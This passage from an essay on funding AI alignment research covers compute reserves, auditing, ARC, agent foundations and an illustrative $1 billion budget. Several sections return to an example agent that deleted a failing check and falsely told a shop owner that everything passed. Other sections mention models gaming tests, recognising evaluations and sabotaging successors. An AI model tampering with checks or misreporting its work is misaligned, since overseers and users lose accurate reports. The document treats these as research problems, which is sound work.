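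To avoid idle chips, the operator can lend unused time to jobs that can stop and resume, on condition that alignment researchers get the chips back within, say, two days. The operator could also reserve the right to recall a much larger block in a crisis, using a trigger agreed beforehand. The Institute for Progress proposes moving resources from automated AI research to safety or wider use once a risk threshold is passed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) discusses an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies would stop at common limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to go on. Reaching such a limit is another possible trigger for releasing reserved compute, because the companies would have good reason to want the results.

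Short contracts reduce the damage from obsolescence. A funder with $1 billion could commit a fifth of it each year and adjust the mix of chips, credits and secure machines as it goes. It should also release large amounts of computing time in stages. A team might get 10,000 chip-hours to show that its measure of success works, then 100,000 to test whether the result holds on a bigger model, and a million only after another group has repeated the result. Teams will also need money for salaries, because they can't use the chips without engineers.

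Checking how people use the chips is harder. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job, classify it, estimate how many chips are idle and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the figures, and the companies would publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that they had not counted as capability research. Misreporting should carry legal liability, as it does for financial statements. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that auditors must also look for chips missing from the logs, since a company can log some machines perfectly and do forbidden work on others.

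Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If this means 6% of all compute, it is larger than the 4% that non-capability research receives in their example, so a company could in principle fake the entire reserve. Auditors would do better to check reserved jobs one by one, which is feasible because there are far fewer of them.

These proposals are meant to slow AI down, and their definitions suit that purpose better than they suit a reserve. Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather misclassify harmless work than let capability research through. This caution does little harm under a cap, but in a reserve it could exclude weak-to-strong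 training and much else that alignment researchers most want to try. A reserve could admit such work if reviewers outside the company approve the safety question in advance and the company does not use the resulting models or training data in its products without a separate review. These conditions would be easiest to enforce on a public machine, where the company does not hold the results.

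## Conceptual work that depends on small teams

Reserved chips are no help to researchers who don't yet know what to compute. The agent described earlier, for example, deleted a failing check and told the shop owner that everything passed. It seems natural to say that the agent wanted the checks to pass and didn't care whether customers could pay, but nobody can say what would have to be true of a network's weights for that description to be correct.

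Conceptual work tries to answer questions that researchers have not agreed how to state. They have no measure of whether a new idea is better than an old one, and no quick experiment would settle it. *My research agenda in agent foundations* notes that people often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", and that in such a field confusion is normal and even the basic objects of study are unclear. One of its open questions is how to tell whether a trained network is an agent, or contains one.

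Proving a mathematical conjecture is a crisp task because everyone agrees on what would count as a proof and a computer can check it, even though finding one may take a century. Deciding which conjecture is worth proving is still a fuzzy task. Alignment theorists do both, often in the same week.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations research tries to work out what agents, goals and optimisation are, mostly through mathematics. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) says the field doesn't fit the usual picture of science or mathematics. Scientists want theories that match observations, while mathematicians may study axioms that describe nothing real. Altair wants theories about real agents but finds it hard to see how experiments would help build them.

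*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one of the field's central problems. Textbook decision theories place the agent outside its world, like a person playing a video game, but a real agent is a small part of its world and may have to reason about itself. That reasoning can go wrong even in a trivial choice.

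Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and knows its own source code. It searches for proofs of statements like "if I take the $5, I get $5", then picks the action with the highest proven payoff. It might prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and so take the $5. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so this statement is true because the agent never takes the $10, and every step of the agent's reasoning is valid. Theorists still have no generally accepted account of what "if I took the $10" should mean for an agent that can predict its own choice.

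The field's best-known success is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and four colleagues. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it must give any provable statement a probability of 1. But a reasoner with limited time needs sensible probabilities for statements it hasn't yet checked. *Logical Induction* treats these probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the prices are good if no trader whose strategy can be computed quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

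Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares in "this digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents, for digits too far along to compute in time. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells one share for each digit gains 5 cents per share on average, with no limit on the total profit. To meet the standard, the reasoner has to lower its price to about 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can do this for all such statements at once, though it is far too slow to use.

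MIRI moved its main effort to policy and public communication in 2024. Smaller groups have continued research on agent foundations, including Dovetail, which *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* describes as seeking a mathematical understanding of AI agents. According to the same post, people in the field have not agreed on what agent foundations is. The field produced about ten papers in 2025, which suggests it has a few dozen researchers at most.

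### Hidden knowledge and rare disasters

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, in 2021. ARC began with a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) explains the problem with the example of a model that predicts what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict footage of an untouched vault, even though its internal activity reflects that the money is gone.

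Researchers could train a second network to read this activity and answer "Is the money still there?", but only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, a network that reports the model's information about the money gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people, and nobody has the correct labels for those cases. Researchers need a training method that reliably produces the first kind of network.

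*My Trip*, a visitor's account, describes this as convincing philosophy but reports difficulty thinking of experiments on current models. Other people did think of some, and the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 20 to 40 full-time researchers were working on ways to extract what models know but don't report.

ARC has since moved to the more mathematical question of how to estimate the chance of a disaster too rare to show up in tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If each has a one-in-a-million chance and they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. It would take about 10¹⁸ runs on random inputs to see one, but someone who knew how the detector worked could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total,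 and multiply the results.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that this kind of understanding is always available. For every type of network, there should be an estimator that reads the weights and a short explanation of their structure, and whose error satisfies

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² · variance

The estimator is allowed about as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network would take. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging that many random runs, so the estimator has to do at least as well as sampling in the same time. It must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it computes its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

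ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account on ARC's website, illustrates the idea with prime numbers. Each number below 2³⁰ is given a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. A sampler that estimates the average from 1,000 random numbers would typically be wrong by about 0.03. A mechanistic estimator starts from zero, because there is reason to expect the values to cancel, and corrects only for the numbers it checks. If the 1,000 values add up to 30, its estimate is 30/2³⁰, or about 0.00000003. The true average is within 0.0001 of zero, so this estimate is much closer than the sampler's. It relies on the values behaving as if they were independent, which the account describes as unproved but a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis.

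The first version of the principle was flawed because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the same network. Much conceptual work consists of finding and fixing flaws like this one.

By 2026 ARC had estimators that beat sampling on simple networks with random weights, provided the networks were wide and not too deep. It could not yet fully explain trained networks with only a few hundred weights. ARC also hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but according to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined conjecture.

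Christiano came back to lead ARC in 2026 after a period advising governments and AI developers. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He is fairly confident that every behaviour of a network has a good explanation, but thinks there is a less than even chance that finding one is about as easy as training the network. He expects the next few years of ARC's work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

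### Natural abstractions

An AI can't protect customers' interests if none of its concepts corresponds to "customer". John Wentworth, an independent researcher, suspects that very different minds will form largely the same concepts when they study the same world, because only a little information about any object affects things far from it. If he is right, people may be able to find their own concepts inside an AI.

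Wentworth and David Lorell have made part of this idea precise. Take two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, such as two long series of tosses of the same bent coin. A summary S is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Once someone knows S, X₁ tells them nothing more about X₂.
- Someone can work out S from X₁ alone, or from X₂ alone.

The coin's bias comes very close to meeting both. Suppose two agents have found natural summaries, S and T. Given S, the two sets of observations are independent, so T worked out from X₁ must be independent of T worked out from X₂. These are the same quantity, and a quantity that is independent of itself must be constant, so anyone who knows S also knows T. By the same argument in reverse, anyone who knows T also knows S. The agents can therefore translate between their concepts, however different their minds are.

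In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell extend the result to summaries that approximately meet the conditions. Applying the result is the hard part, because nobody has shown that honesty or harm is a natural summary of anything, and researchers lack a dependable way to find such summaries in a large network. This agenda, too, produced about ten papers in 2025.

### Singular learning theory

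Singular learning theory comes from the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe, and deals with models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Its main quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which measures how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as the permitted error ε gets smaller. Leaving out a logarithmic factor,

volume ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If its error is a² + b², the settings with an error below 0.0001 cover an area of about 0.0003. If its error is a²b², they cover about 0.22, or 700 times as much, because either weight can take any value while the other is close to zero. The learning coefficient is 1 for the first model and ½ for the second.

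Given n training examples, an ideal statistical learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

n · error + λ · ln(n)

Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.101 and a λ of 5, while a complicated one has an error of 0.100 and a λ of 50. The learner uses the simple solution for about the first 600,000 examples, then switches quite suddenly to the complicated one. Alignment researchers look for similar jumps in the training of real networks, hoping to notice when a model acquires a dangerous ability or a deceptive strategy.

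This is the least purely conceptual of the four agendas, because researchers can measure λ approximately and compare it with what a network learns. It may also be the largest. The *Shallow Review* estimates that 10 to 50 full-time researchers worked on it and related studies of training in 2025, and lists 14 publications. The theory describes an ideal learner, but developers train networks by adjusting weights step by step, and how closely the theory matches this process is an open question. Joar Skalse, one of the critics the review lists, has argued that the theory does not by itself explain why networks do well on new data.

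### Would more people help?

Those who think a large budget would be wasted on this research claim that few people can judge it, that insights have to come one after another, that newcomers use up experts' time, and that large funders reward what they can count.

Experienced safety researchers agreed only 53% of the time, before discussion, when Baig and colleagues asked them which of two proposals was better. But theorists can reject a bad idea more easily than they can recognise a good one. ARC discards an algorithm as soon as anyone can tell a plausible story of how it would eventually fail, so it rejects most ideas quickly, on paper. It admits that this may also rule out methods that would have worked because of some helpful feature of real networks.

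ARC's history gives some support to the claim that insights are serial. It published its report on latent knowledge in 2021 and a paper on heuristic arguments, the forerunner of its present approach, in 2022. The matching sampling principle followed in 2025. A staff of a hundred probably could not have started on the principle in 2021. Much of the work has since become "extremely parallelizable", according to *A Mike's-Eye View*, because academics can each build an estimator for the type of network or computation they know best. Estimators for real-world data still require too much background to hand out in this way. The serial share of conceptual work can evidently fall a long way once someone has found the right statement, although Soares treats it as fixed in his toy model.

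Training a newcomer takes a fairly small share of a mentor's time. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page from a mentoring programme, promises each newcomer at least an hour a week with an ARC mentor and says that two or three hours is not unusual. Most of ARC's staff first come as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, so trying one out takes roughly 10 to 30 hours of a mentor's time. At three hours a week each, one newcomer would take up 7.5% of a mentor's 40-hour week, and five could take up 37.5%. A small group can therefore double fairly comfortably, with one newcomer per mentor, but would struggle to grow sixfold at once, with five per mentor.

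ARC also provided a good test of what happens when funders reward scores. In 2026 it turned one of its problems into a contest, asking entrants to estimate the average output of a random network as accurately as possible within a fixed amount of computing. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists a total prize pool of more than $150,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. The response was large for such a small field. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one entrant found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had scored better than his own, but almost none of them came with an explanation. The census concludes that prizes for scores reward entrants for keeping their methods to themselves, while prizes for contributions reward publishing. ARC had partly planned for this and announced a separate prize for the best idea described in a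 technical report.

### Buying many small teams

A funder who accepts all four claims can still spend more by backing many small teams that work independently. The largest attempt so far is AISI's Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with about £15 million. The year before, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave about $12 million to technical alignment research, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

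UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then, total funding had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

AISI wanted ideas from outside the existing field. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that it deliberately chose areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges its questions by discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Several of the winning projects are plainly conceptual:

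- Ben Van Roy of Stanford will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is how a designer could shape an AI system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.
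- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, are studying a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

These people already had posts and reputations in their own fields, so the money paid for new thinking without years of training new theorists first. AISI still needed expert judgement. Each shortlisted team was to spend four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor before an expert review. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) scheduled decisions for November, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* did not announce the grants until February 20, 2026.

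The rules also suit experiments better than theory. AISI assessed proposals partly on feasibility, and it normally pays grants monthly in arrears, provided teams report against milestones. A theorist who spends half a year finding out that a promising definition fails may have made progress, but will have trouble reporting it as a milestone.

The funding may also not last. UK AISI said in February that the next round would open in the summer. A later notice in its *The Alignment Project* says that AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Few professors will reorganise their research around funding that may end after one round.

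The Alignment Project gives a rough idea of how much money this approach could use. At the average grant, funding all 101 shortlisted projects would have cost about £45 million, and funding every application about £360 million. Only the second figure is on the scale of a megaproject, and spending that much would mean funding hundreds of proposals that reviewers rejected, as well as many that were experimental. Reviewers make mistakes, especially about unusual ideas, so a funder might sensibly support more than 60 projects. The funder would do better to divide the money among several panels with different tastes than to enlarge one panel's list, since teams chosen by the same people are likely to share blind spots.

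### What AI mathematics changes

In 2026, AI systems settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were settled within six months, during a wave of AI results. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve (*How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, New York Times, 2026). The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, according to computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), is based on an algorithm that a Claude model found without human help. On December 2, Anthropic published a five-page counterexample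 by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself.

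Mathematicians had stated both questions precisely many years earlier, so the AI systems had exact criteria for an answer. Alignment theorists can now expect quick answers to questions of the same kind. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, was proved with AI assistance in November. If ARC's account of the prime-number example is right, the estimator in that example no longer relies on an unproved assumption. But ARC still has to decide what "mechanistic" means, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't settle that.

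Fast proofs should help conceptual work indirectly. A theorist proposes a definition, works out what follows from it, finds an absurd consequence and tries again. Suppose working out the consequences takes three months and thinking of the next definition takes one. If AI reduces the three months to a day, the theorist can try about four times as many definitions in a year. An AI might have found the flaw in the first version of the matching sampling principle within minutes. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes a similar cycle at ARC, where progress on technical problems clarified the larger questions, which then suggested new technical problems.

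The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also created conceptual work. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and they now need to find out which of those conclusions still hold and what to assume in place of the hypothesis.

There is much less evidence that AI can supply the definitions. ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, partly as an experiment, but said in its announcement that it wasn't sure whether it could learn anything general from winning entries produced mostly by AI. One contestant recalled that GPT-5.6 Sol had found no significant improvement on its own. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two open-ended projects, but chose poorly what to investigate. Christiano thinks conceptual research by AI may remain "slop", meaning work that looks good in the short term, even after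 AI has accelerated much else. Even so, he is hiring someone to automate as much of ARC's technical work as possible.

ARC's approach may suit AI better than most conceptual work does, because people don't need to understand the explanations it uses. An explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network, provided that an algorithm can use it to make accurate estimates. People would still have to choose which quantity to estimate.

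### Doubts about whether the work is necessary

Developers built today's models without solving the $5-and-$10 problem, and no frontier company is known to use logical induction. Critics reasonably ask why the next generation of models would need this kind of theory. One reader of Altair's post compared agent foundations to string theory, because both deal with objects nobody can test, such as idealised superintelligent agents. Another argued that it takes experiments to show whether a mathematical framework describes anything real.

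Defenders of agent foundations answered that they want to understand agency in general and to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. They also pointed to Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison is partly fair, but engineers soon built machines that matched Turing's theory, whereas the field has existed for more than a decade and has not yet produced a prediction that developers rely on.

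One reader of *Returning to ARC* raised a different objection, arguing that alignment is a relationship between a model, the people it serves and their circumstances, so even a perfect explanation of the model would not show whether it was aligned. For instance, the agent's deletion of the check would be fine if the shop owner had asked for it. *A Mike's-Eye View* largely agrees, and calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. An accurate estimate of how often a model would sabotage its successor would still be very valuable, because people agree that models shouldn't do this.

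Christiano gives only a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Otherwise, developers could in principle succeed by using those methods more carefully, and he considers this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. Another reader thought he was far too optimistic about existing methods and doubted that any current technique could scale much further. If Christiano is right, conceptual work is insurance against a fairly likely failure, which justifies a steady budget but not most of the money.

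He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance its researchers will know within 6 to 12 months. Theorists rarely give funders such a time frame. Agent foundations and natural abstractions have no comparable deadline, so anyone who funds them for ten years will have to rely mainly on the researchers' own judgment of their progress.

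## The order of funding and the growth of small ideas into large programmes

Conceptual work needs little money, but several more expensive agendas can't get far until somebody has worked out what to measure. A funder therefore has to decide what to fund first, as well as how much to give.

### How the agendas feed one another

Suppose a funder wants training that stops agents from deleting failing checks. Somebody first has to define tampering, since deleting a check is fine if the shop owner asked for it. Researchers can then use an evaluation to count how often agents tamper, and run it on model organisms that tamper only in particular circumstances to find out what it misses. Once the score is reliable, AARs can try hundreds of training methods against it and use reserved compute to repeat the best ones on larger models.

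| Line of work | What it needs from the others | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual work | Results that current ideas can't explain | Definitions of what to measure |
| Evaluations | A definition and a secure place to run agents | Scores for methods and models |
| Model organisms | A flaw specific enough to plant | A check on tests and auditing tools |
| Expert feedback | Tasks that specialists judge reliably | Answer keys for oversight methods |
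| Interpretability | Models with known flaws to practise on | Evidence beyond what a model writes |
| Mathematical guarantees | A specification | Barriers that contain experiments |
| Automated research | Scores that agents can't easily game | Training methods, and examples of gaming |
| Reserved compute | Experiments worth running | The capacity to run them |

Results also inform the earlier steps. If an AAR's model gets a perfect score and still tampers in real use, the test or the definition was incomplete. Waiting for theorists to finish before paying for any tests would be a mistake, because theorists get much of their material from failed tests. Buying most of the compute first would be worse, because the chips would lose value before good experiments were ready to run on them.

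### Output depends on the scarcest input

Suppose a programme has $40 million for running AARs and ten alignment problems with sound tests. Each problem can use twenty searches at $50,000 each, or $1 million in all, before further searching stops finding much. Then

problems searched = min(compute budget / $1 million, number of sound tests)

The $40 million compute budget would cover forty problems, but the programme can search only ten because it has sound tests for only ten. Doubling the number of sound tests would let it search twenty, while doubling the compute budget to $80 million would add none. At $40 million, compute becomes the limit only when the programme has more than forty tests.

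The example assumes that compute can't replace tests at all. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, as in the example, extra compute is useless without extra tests. Above one, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this idea to the tasks within research and proves that, for σ below one, even unlimited compute can't raise research capacity above

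L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is human labour and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is ten times what people could do alone when σ is close to zero, as in Amdahl's law, and a hundred times when σ is 0.5.

The value of σ is very uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated it for compute and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per researcher, which gave an estimate of 2.58. But experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive, and when Whitfill and Wu counted those experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was about zero. They had only 27 observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research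 as for training.

Their data cover AI research in general, and a shortage of sound tests is a different problem from a shortage of researchers. An AAR with a bad test and more compute mostly finds better ways to beat the test, so compute is probably a poor substitute for labour for now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that human labour can hold research back if agents help with only some parts of the work. If AI learns to design sound tests, compute will replace some of the missing labour and the example will be too pessimistic.

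### How weak-to-strong supervision became searchable

Research on training a strong model with a weak teacher began as a small project and grew into work that funders could support on a large scale. In 2023, twelve researchers at OpenAI were studying how people could supervise models much smarter than themselves. Earlier researchers had mostly studied this through theory and toy problems, or by looking at how people supervised existing models, which were not yet smarter than their supervisors. One theoretical version of the problem was eliciting latent knowledge, which ARC illustrated with the example of the burgled vault.

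In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small model. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Rewarding GPT-4 for confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much worse on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, and no method worked in every setting. By 2026, a team of automated alignment researchers (AARs) could search for better methods in five days.

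Three things made this possible.

1. **A measure.** Burns and colleagues defined performance gap recovered, which puts methods on a common scale. Without it, the AARs would have produced a pile of ideas for people to argue about.
2. **A cheap experiment that anyone could repeat.** It works with any pair of weak and strong models and needs no human subjects. In the 2026 study, Wen and colleagues chose models small enough for each training run to take less than two hours.
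3. **Results that others could build on.** The OpenAI team published its code. Wen and colleagues gave the AARs working versions of earlier methods and later released their own test environment. Two of the original researchers, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, also worked on the 2026 study.

When AARs tackled ten alignment failures in August 2026, some of the groundwork was in place. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) explains that many such failures already had public benchmarks, unlike scalable oversight or the extraction of hidden knowledge. Anthropic has since released the software that ran the search for mitigations, so other groups can add more failures.

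A problem can meet all three conditions and still be a poor stand-in for the real one. Burns and colleagues warned that a small model's mistakes may differ from people's, and may be easier for the stronger model it trains to avoid copying. Their strong models had also been trained on much text by capable people, so getting human-level answers from them may have been artificially easy. Training data will contain no such text on questions that only a superhuman model can answer.

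The AARs searched for methods, but people had invented the problem and its measure. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent such problems and measures only at a later stage of automation, when people would mainly evaluate the work and allocate resources, as a funding body does. Until then, a funder who wants more problems suited to this kind of search has to pay people to invent them.

### Scaling too early and being overtaken

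A funder can spend heavily on a method before anyone knows whether it is sound, as interpretability teams did when they improved sparse autoencoders without knowing what score would be good enough. The usual warning sign is that a method keeps improving on its own measure but doesn't help anyone do a separate task. Other warning signs are that a much simpler method does equally well, or that only the inventors can get good results. Before spending $100 million on an auditing tool, for example, a funder could pay another laboratory perhaps $1 million to try it on sealed model organisms and compare it with ordinary chat.

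A funder can also pay for results that general progress in AI will soon produce anyway. ARIA avoided this when it cancelled its £18 million machine-learning competition. Funders can watch for this risk by tracking how well ordinary models do without any work aimed at the problem. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely with general ability and training compute. Developers could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

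Suppose three yearly generations of ordinary models score 40%, 55% and 70% on a test of honesty. If the trend continues, next year's models will score about 85% anyway, so a project aiming for that score next year would add little. A project that could reach 85% with this year's model might be worth funding, especially if companies are about to release that model widely. The trend could also be misleading, because a more capable model may only have learned what an honest answer looks like.

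General progress in AI makes some problems worse. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, so waiting for the next generation of models won't produce evaluations that models can't detect. Problems like this deserve early funding if someone has a sound way to study them.

### What experts would fund

Bowkis and colleagues consider dividing resources between research directions a hard task to supervise. Surveys at least show where experts agree, though experts can also share mistaken views about priorities.

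The most detailed ranking is in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The team invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 rated at least one of 105 research areas between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated each area from 1 to 5 on its importance for preventing severe harm from AI and on its tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The team multiplied the two averages to rank the 76 areas with enough ratings.

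| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and related traits | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Model organisms | 22 | 4.07 | 3.86 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 |
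| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Formal verification | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 |

The exact ranks mean little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to sixth. Respondents agreed most about evaluation and monitoring and least about verifiable AI architectures, with almost as much disagreement about feature and circuit analysis. A middling average for either of the last two areas can therefore hide both strong support and strong opposition. Formal verification might rank higher now that AI has made proofs so much easier to produce.

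The survey also doesn't show what a billion dollars could do. Eliciting latent knowledge scored high for importance and lower for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that areas like this probably need larger programmes over many years. That is plausible for data-centre security, which also scored higher for importance than for tractability, but a low tractability score could equally mean that the area lacks ideas and that more money wouldn't help.

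Alignment researchers had expressed similar preferences a year earlier. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 of them, almost all recruited through an online forum. They were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, and least excited about theory. But they generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment or that it covered the plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues suspect that the popular areas attract people because progress there is quick and measurable. Their company, AE Studio, has an interest in this explanation because it works on neglected approaches, but the explanation fits the results.

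A newer ranking covers security rather than alignment. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues interviewed more than 20 experts and held a workshop with 14 people. A national strategy for deterring attacks on AI systems ranked first for importance. An open collection of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness, followed by standards for red-teaming. Three of the researchers disclosed that they work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming.

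*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, doesn't rank its priorities by score. It calls for evaluations that still work when a model recognises them, ways to verify AI that supervises other AI, and work to help society withstand failures and misuse. Experts thus consistently support evaluation, but none of these exercises asked them to divide a large budget.

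### An illustrative $1 billion

The five-year division below is only an illustration, and reasonable people could halve or double most of the amounts. The right-hand column is for a reader who thinks conceptual problems come first.

| Use | Main division | Concepts first |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and secure test facilities | $280 million | $180 million |
| Expert feedback | $130 million | $80 million |
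| Interpretability | $120 million | $90 million |
| Reserved compute | $100 million | $50 million |
| Conceptual work | $100 million | $250 million |
| Model organisms | $90 million | $50 million |
| Mathematical guarantees | $40 million | $30 million |
| Automated research | $40 million | $20 million |
| Held back for later | $100 million | $250 million |

Evaluations get the most funding because many people can divide up the work and many laboratories can reuse the software and containment. Most of the $56 million a year should pay for permanent staff, since tests go out of date quickly.

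Expert feedback is limited mainly by specialists' time, which money can buy. At $130 an hour, its share of the budget would buy 200,000 hours a year, mostly for answer keys and oversight experiments. Research on model organisms produces results a computer can grade, but its share is smaller because distinct flaws are scarce.

**Interpretability** gets $24 million a year, enough for about 24 researchers and their computing. They would work on monitors and tools for answering particular questions that other people can test on planted flaws. The money also covers the trial catalogue of one open model's neurons.

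**Mathematical guarantees** get a small share, for verified barriers around experiments, because most of what they could do with more money is cybersecurity.

Automated research could spend its $40 million on forty problems at $1 million each, if the evaluation funding produces that many sound tests. It should receive little in the first year and more as the tests become available. Reserved compute should grow at the same pace, because its experiments are easy to divide and its hardware ages quickly. At $3 per chip-hour, its full share would buy an average of 6.7 million chip-hours a year.

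Conceptual work meets few of the conditions for absorbing money. Its results are hard to grade and often don't build on one another, and ideas are scarcer than equipment. At $400,000 per person a year, however, $100 million would support 50 theorists for five years, and separate teams would bring more independent chances of a breakthrough. The money held back would go to an idea that, during the programme, gains a way to measure progress, a cheap experiment and reusable results, as weak-to-strong supervision already has.

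Someone who puts concepts first might argue that a large evaluation programme would measure the wrong thing, because nobody can yet define deception well enough to test for it. On that view, the theorists should start immediately, since work that must be done in sequence gains most from an early start. Their funding would still have to grow gradually, because newcomers need mentors. A programme that supported 50 theorists in the first year, 100 in the second and 150 in each of the next three would spend $240 million on them.

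The concepts-first division still leaves $180 million for evaluations, because companies will keep releasing models while the theorists work, and surprising test results may show which definitions are wrong. Half of the money taken from the other agendas goes to conceptual work and half to the $250 million reserve. The funder would release the reserve when a new definition led to a measure that predicted something existing tests had missed. If that didn't happen within five years, the funder should keep the money rather than spend it to meet a deadline.
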